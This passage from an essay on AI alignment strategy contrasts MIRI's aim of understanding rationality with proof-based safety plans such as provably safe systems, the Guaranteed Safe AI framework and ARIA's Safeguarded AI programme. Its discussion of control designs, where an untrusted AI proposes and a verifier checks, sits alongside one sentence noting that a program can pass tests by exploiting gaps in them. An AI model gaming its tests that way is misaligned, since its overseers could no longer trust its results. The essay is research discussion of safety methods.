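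Understanding a concept like momentum lets you prove things about it. A physics student who understands Newton's laws can prove that two colliding balls keep the same total momentum. But a concept like fitness can be understood without proof. Biologists understand why overusing antibiotics produces resistant bacteria, and can warn doctors about it, though they have no formula for the fitness of a bacterium. So if MIRI's researchers were realists in Ngo's sense, and thought rationality was like momentum, the critics would have a good case that asking for understanding amounts to asking for proof.

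In a review of Ngo's essay, Demski called it a straw man of the view it was trying to describe, and wrote that his own position and MIRI's were closer to "rationality is like fitness". The theory of evolution was well worth discovering even though fitness has no equation. In Demski's analogy, MIRI was telling biologists that they should want to invent that theory, while its critics were telling them that they didn't need it.

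Shah then proposed a narrower question, which Demski accepted as a crux: is there a theory of rationality precise enough "to build hierarchies of abstraction"? A programmer who writes x + y in Python doesn't have to think about how the processor adds two numbers, because the levels underneath almost never cause surprises. Engineers can therefore stack many levels, from logic gates up to a search engine. An imprecise theory can't support as many levels. If each of ten levels worked only 90% of the time, and the failures were independent, all ten would work at once only about 35% of the time.

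Shah guessed that theories of rationality would always be too imprecise for this. He also thought real AGI would be at least two levels above them. In his view, MIRI's theories would first have to change how people do machine learning, and machine learning would then have to produce the AGI. Demski answered that high confidence doesn't require a theory that predicts everything, only a few very likely assumptions, as in computer security. Shah replied that those assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that an imprecise theory makes them hard to state.

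If Shah is right, MIRI's theories won't provide the confidence it asks for, whether or not anyone states it as a theorem. That is a more serious problem for MIRI than the charge that it secretly wants proofs.

The dispute arises partly because people disagree about how useful MIRI's theories are supposed to be. *Something like realism about rationality* suggests that MIRI would be satisfied if its theories helped AGI designers about as much as Bayesian statistics helps machine-learning researchers today. Those researchers use it to explain why some methods work, and seldom prove that a finished system obeys it. Skeptics may be looking for a theory that specifies an AGI from axioms. Understanding requires much less than proof by the first standard, but about as much by the second.

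According to the page, Ngo questioned whether a precise theory of rationality exists, while Shah questioned whether having one would help to align an AGI. Ngo apparently wrote later that he had come to hold a view very close to the realism he had criticized.

### Strategies that do rest on proof

Tegmark and Omohundro openly require proof, which makes them a useful comparison for MIRI. *Provably safe systems* calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI" in its subtitle. They argue that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find a weakness and exploit it. They want powerful hardware to run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Other devices would check a proof or a cryptographic signature before acting.

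In one of their examples, terrorists try to use an AGI to design and release a deadly virus. The plan fails at every stage. The AI that designs molecules will only produce designs that are provably safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones meant to spread the virus will start without a proof of safety.

With a device like this, proof can substitute for understanding the AI that gives the instructions. An inscrutable AI can propose an action and supply a proof that the action is safe. The device then checks the proof, whose validity doesn't depend on the AI's motives, so the owner doesn't need to trust the AI either. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for the formal language MetaMath that takes only 300 lines of Python. They would still like to understand AI systems better, because they think neural networks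 are too messy to verify and want to convert what the networks have learned into ordinary code.

MIRI wanted nearly the opposite of what Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. Soares hoped to understand how an AI reasons and doubted that people would be able to prove strong claims about it. So neither understanding nor proof guarantees the other. An AI may pass Tegmark and Omohundro's check even though nobody understands its reasoning, and builders who understand an AI's reasoning well may still be unable to prove what it will do.

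In 2024 David Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and others published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes a general framework for this kind of strategy. It has three parts, and each has at most a distant relative in MIRI's work:

| Part | What it does | Nearest thing in MIRI's work |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world | Very little. Yudkowsky wanted theorems about the AI's reasoning, not its environment |
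| Specification | States which effects are acceptable | A formal condition that an AI's successors share its goal. MIRI hoped an AI could learn what the goal should be |
| Verifier | Checks that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model | Idealized agents that demand proofs about their successors, and the project on reflection in HOL |

Nobody can prove a theorem about what an AI will do to the world without a world model. MIRI wasn't working on one, so its papers could not have led to a proof of good outcomes unless someone added that large missing part. In MIRI's models, an AI also checks its own successor, while Tegmark and Omohundro want human-controlled hardware to check the AI.

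### What became of the British program

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a strategy of this kind with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan included all three parts of the framework. ARIA would fund a language for writing world models and specifications and checking proof certificates. It also wanted a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with numerical safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the machine-learning part.

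In November 2025 ARIA stopped the selection for that money shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He therefore thought many of the abilities ARIA wanted to pay for would soon arrive anyway, and he would probably have rejected every team. ARIA later canceled the second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but by its account, progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

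Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that countries had become less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The program moved the £18 million into tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and mathematical models, and it now concentrates on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

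ARIA didn't give up on proof, which it expects AI to make available for many more systems. But it did give up hope of soon making proof a condition for deploying powerful AI, the part of the program most like the strategy critics attributed to MIRI. Its reasons concerned the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement. They support the old worry that a proof would come too late to affect the AI that people build, but they don't show that such a proof is impossible.

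### If proofs become cheap

In 2019 one participant in the LessWrong discussion compared two ways to become confident in an AI. Researchers could formalize "running this AI will be beneficial" and prove it, or they could look for flaws in the design directly and prove narrower claims. The first way leaves less to check, because any flaw would have to be in the formal statement rather than anywhere in the design. But people could become confident in that statement only through many failed attempts to find a flaw in it. The proof might also require a lot of resources, and designing the AI so that a proof was possible might make it less competitive.

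The effort of producing proofs is now much less of an objection. Tegmark and Omohundro reported that an AI system proved 56.5% of MetaMath theorems in 2020 and another proved 82.6% in 2022. AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of hard theorems. Dalrymple also expects proof to be a good way to train AI, because a program can pass tests by exploiting gaps in them, while a proof must cover every case.

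Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they thought the last two were the hard ones, and AI is making those two easier. They want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI helping them make sure that nothing is missing. Some specifications are easy enough to write. One of their examples is that nobody should be able to get into a computer without valid credentials. They put off the question of how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct".

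When proofs are easy to produce, mistakes in the specification become relatively more important. In the example with five assumptions and 200 steps, a proof would reduce the maximum risk from 25% to 5%, but further proofs from the same assumptions would not reduce it again. Ammann similarly argues that as verification grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to understand and check. Her plan includes tools for finding unusual cases and hidden assumptions. One possible specification sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. Someone has to decide what counts as harmful and how much risk is acceptable, and the world model has to predict correctly what would happen if the AI did nothing.

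Wentworth's argument is also weaker if AI makes proofs easy to produce. When people had to find proofs themselves, having one was fairly good evidence that they understood the system. An AI can produce a proof so long that nobody reads it, and a checker can confirm it in a moment. People then know that the theorem is true but may have no idea why. This hardly matters for a sorting program, because the theorem covers almost everything users want to know. It matters much more for an AI in a world that differs from the model used in the proof.

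*Why theorems*, a short defense of theorems in alignment research, gives the example of a proof that a piece of software will accept correction in a world that follows Newton's physics. The real world is quantum, but the theorem might still be strong evidence about it, "depending on the details". Judging those details requires knowing where the proof relied on Newton's laws and whether a similar argument would work without them. A skeptical reply argues that even if researchers overcome the Löbian obstacle and calculate guarantees from their assumptions, they will miss something crucial unless they develop AI step by step and learn from the results. Both arguments are reasons to understand more than the statement of the theorem.

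An AI that could quickly prove or refute conjectures would have helped MIRI with some of its work. Its researchers used proofs to find flaws in their own ideas, and they could have discarded bad ideas sooner. But someone first has to state the conjecture. Such an AI might have been little help in the years before logical induction, when MIRI's researchers didn't yet know what to have it prove.

In another LessWrong exchange, a critic of formal approaches argued that it was hopeless to try to prove that a system like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI, would accept correction. The critic thought that realistic assumptions, such as those about people's biases, were too hard to formalize, and that proving anything about very large models was far beyond existing methods. But the critic also wrote that "being able to state theorems about AGI" seemed absolutely necessary for success, though nowhere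 near sufficient. MIRI's staff have asked for something close to this since 2014. They wanted concepts exact enough to define what a safe AI would have to do, and cared less about whether anyone could then prove that a particular AI would do it.

Kosoy apparently replied that people could design AI systems to make proofs easier. A powerful but untrusted part of the AI could make proposals, and a second, rigorous part would carry them out only if the first part proved them safe. This design resembles Muehlhauser's provably correct control layer as well as Tegmark and Omohundro's devices, and it becomes more practical as AI gets better at finding proofs. Someone would still have to give the rigorous part a definition of "safe".
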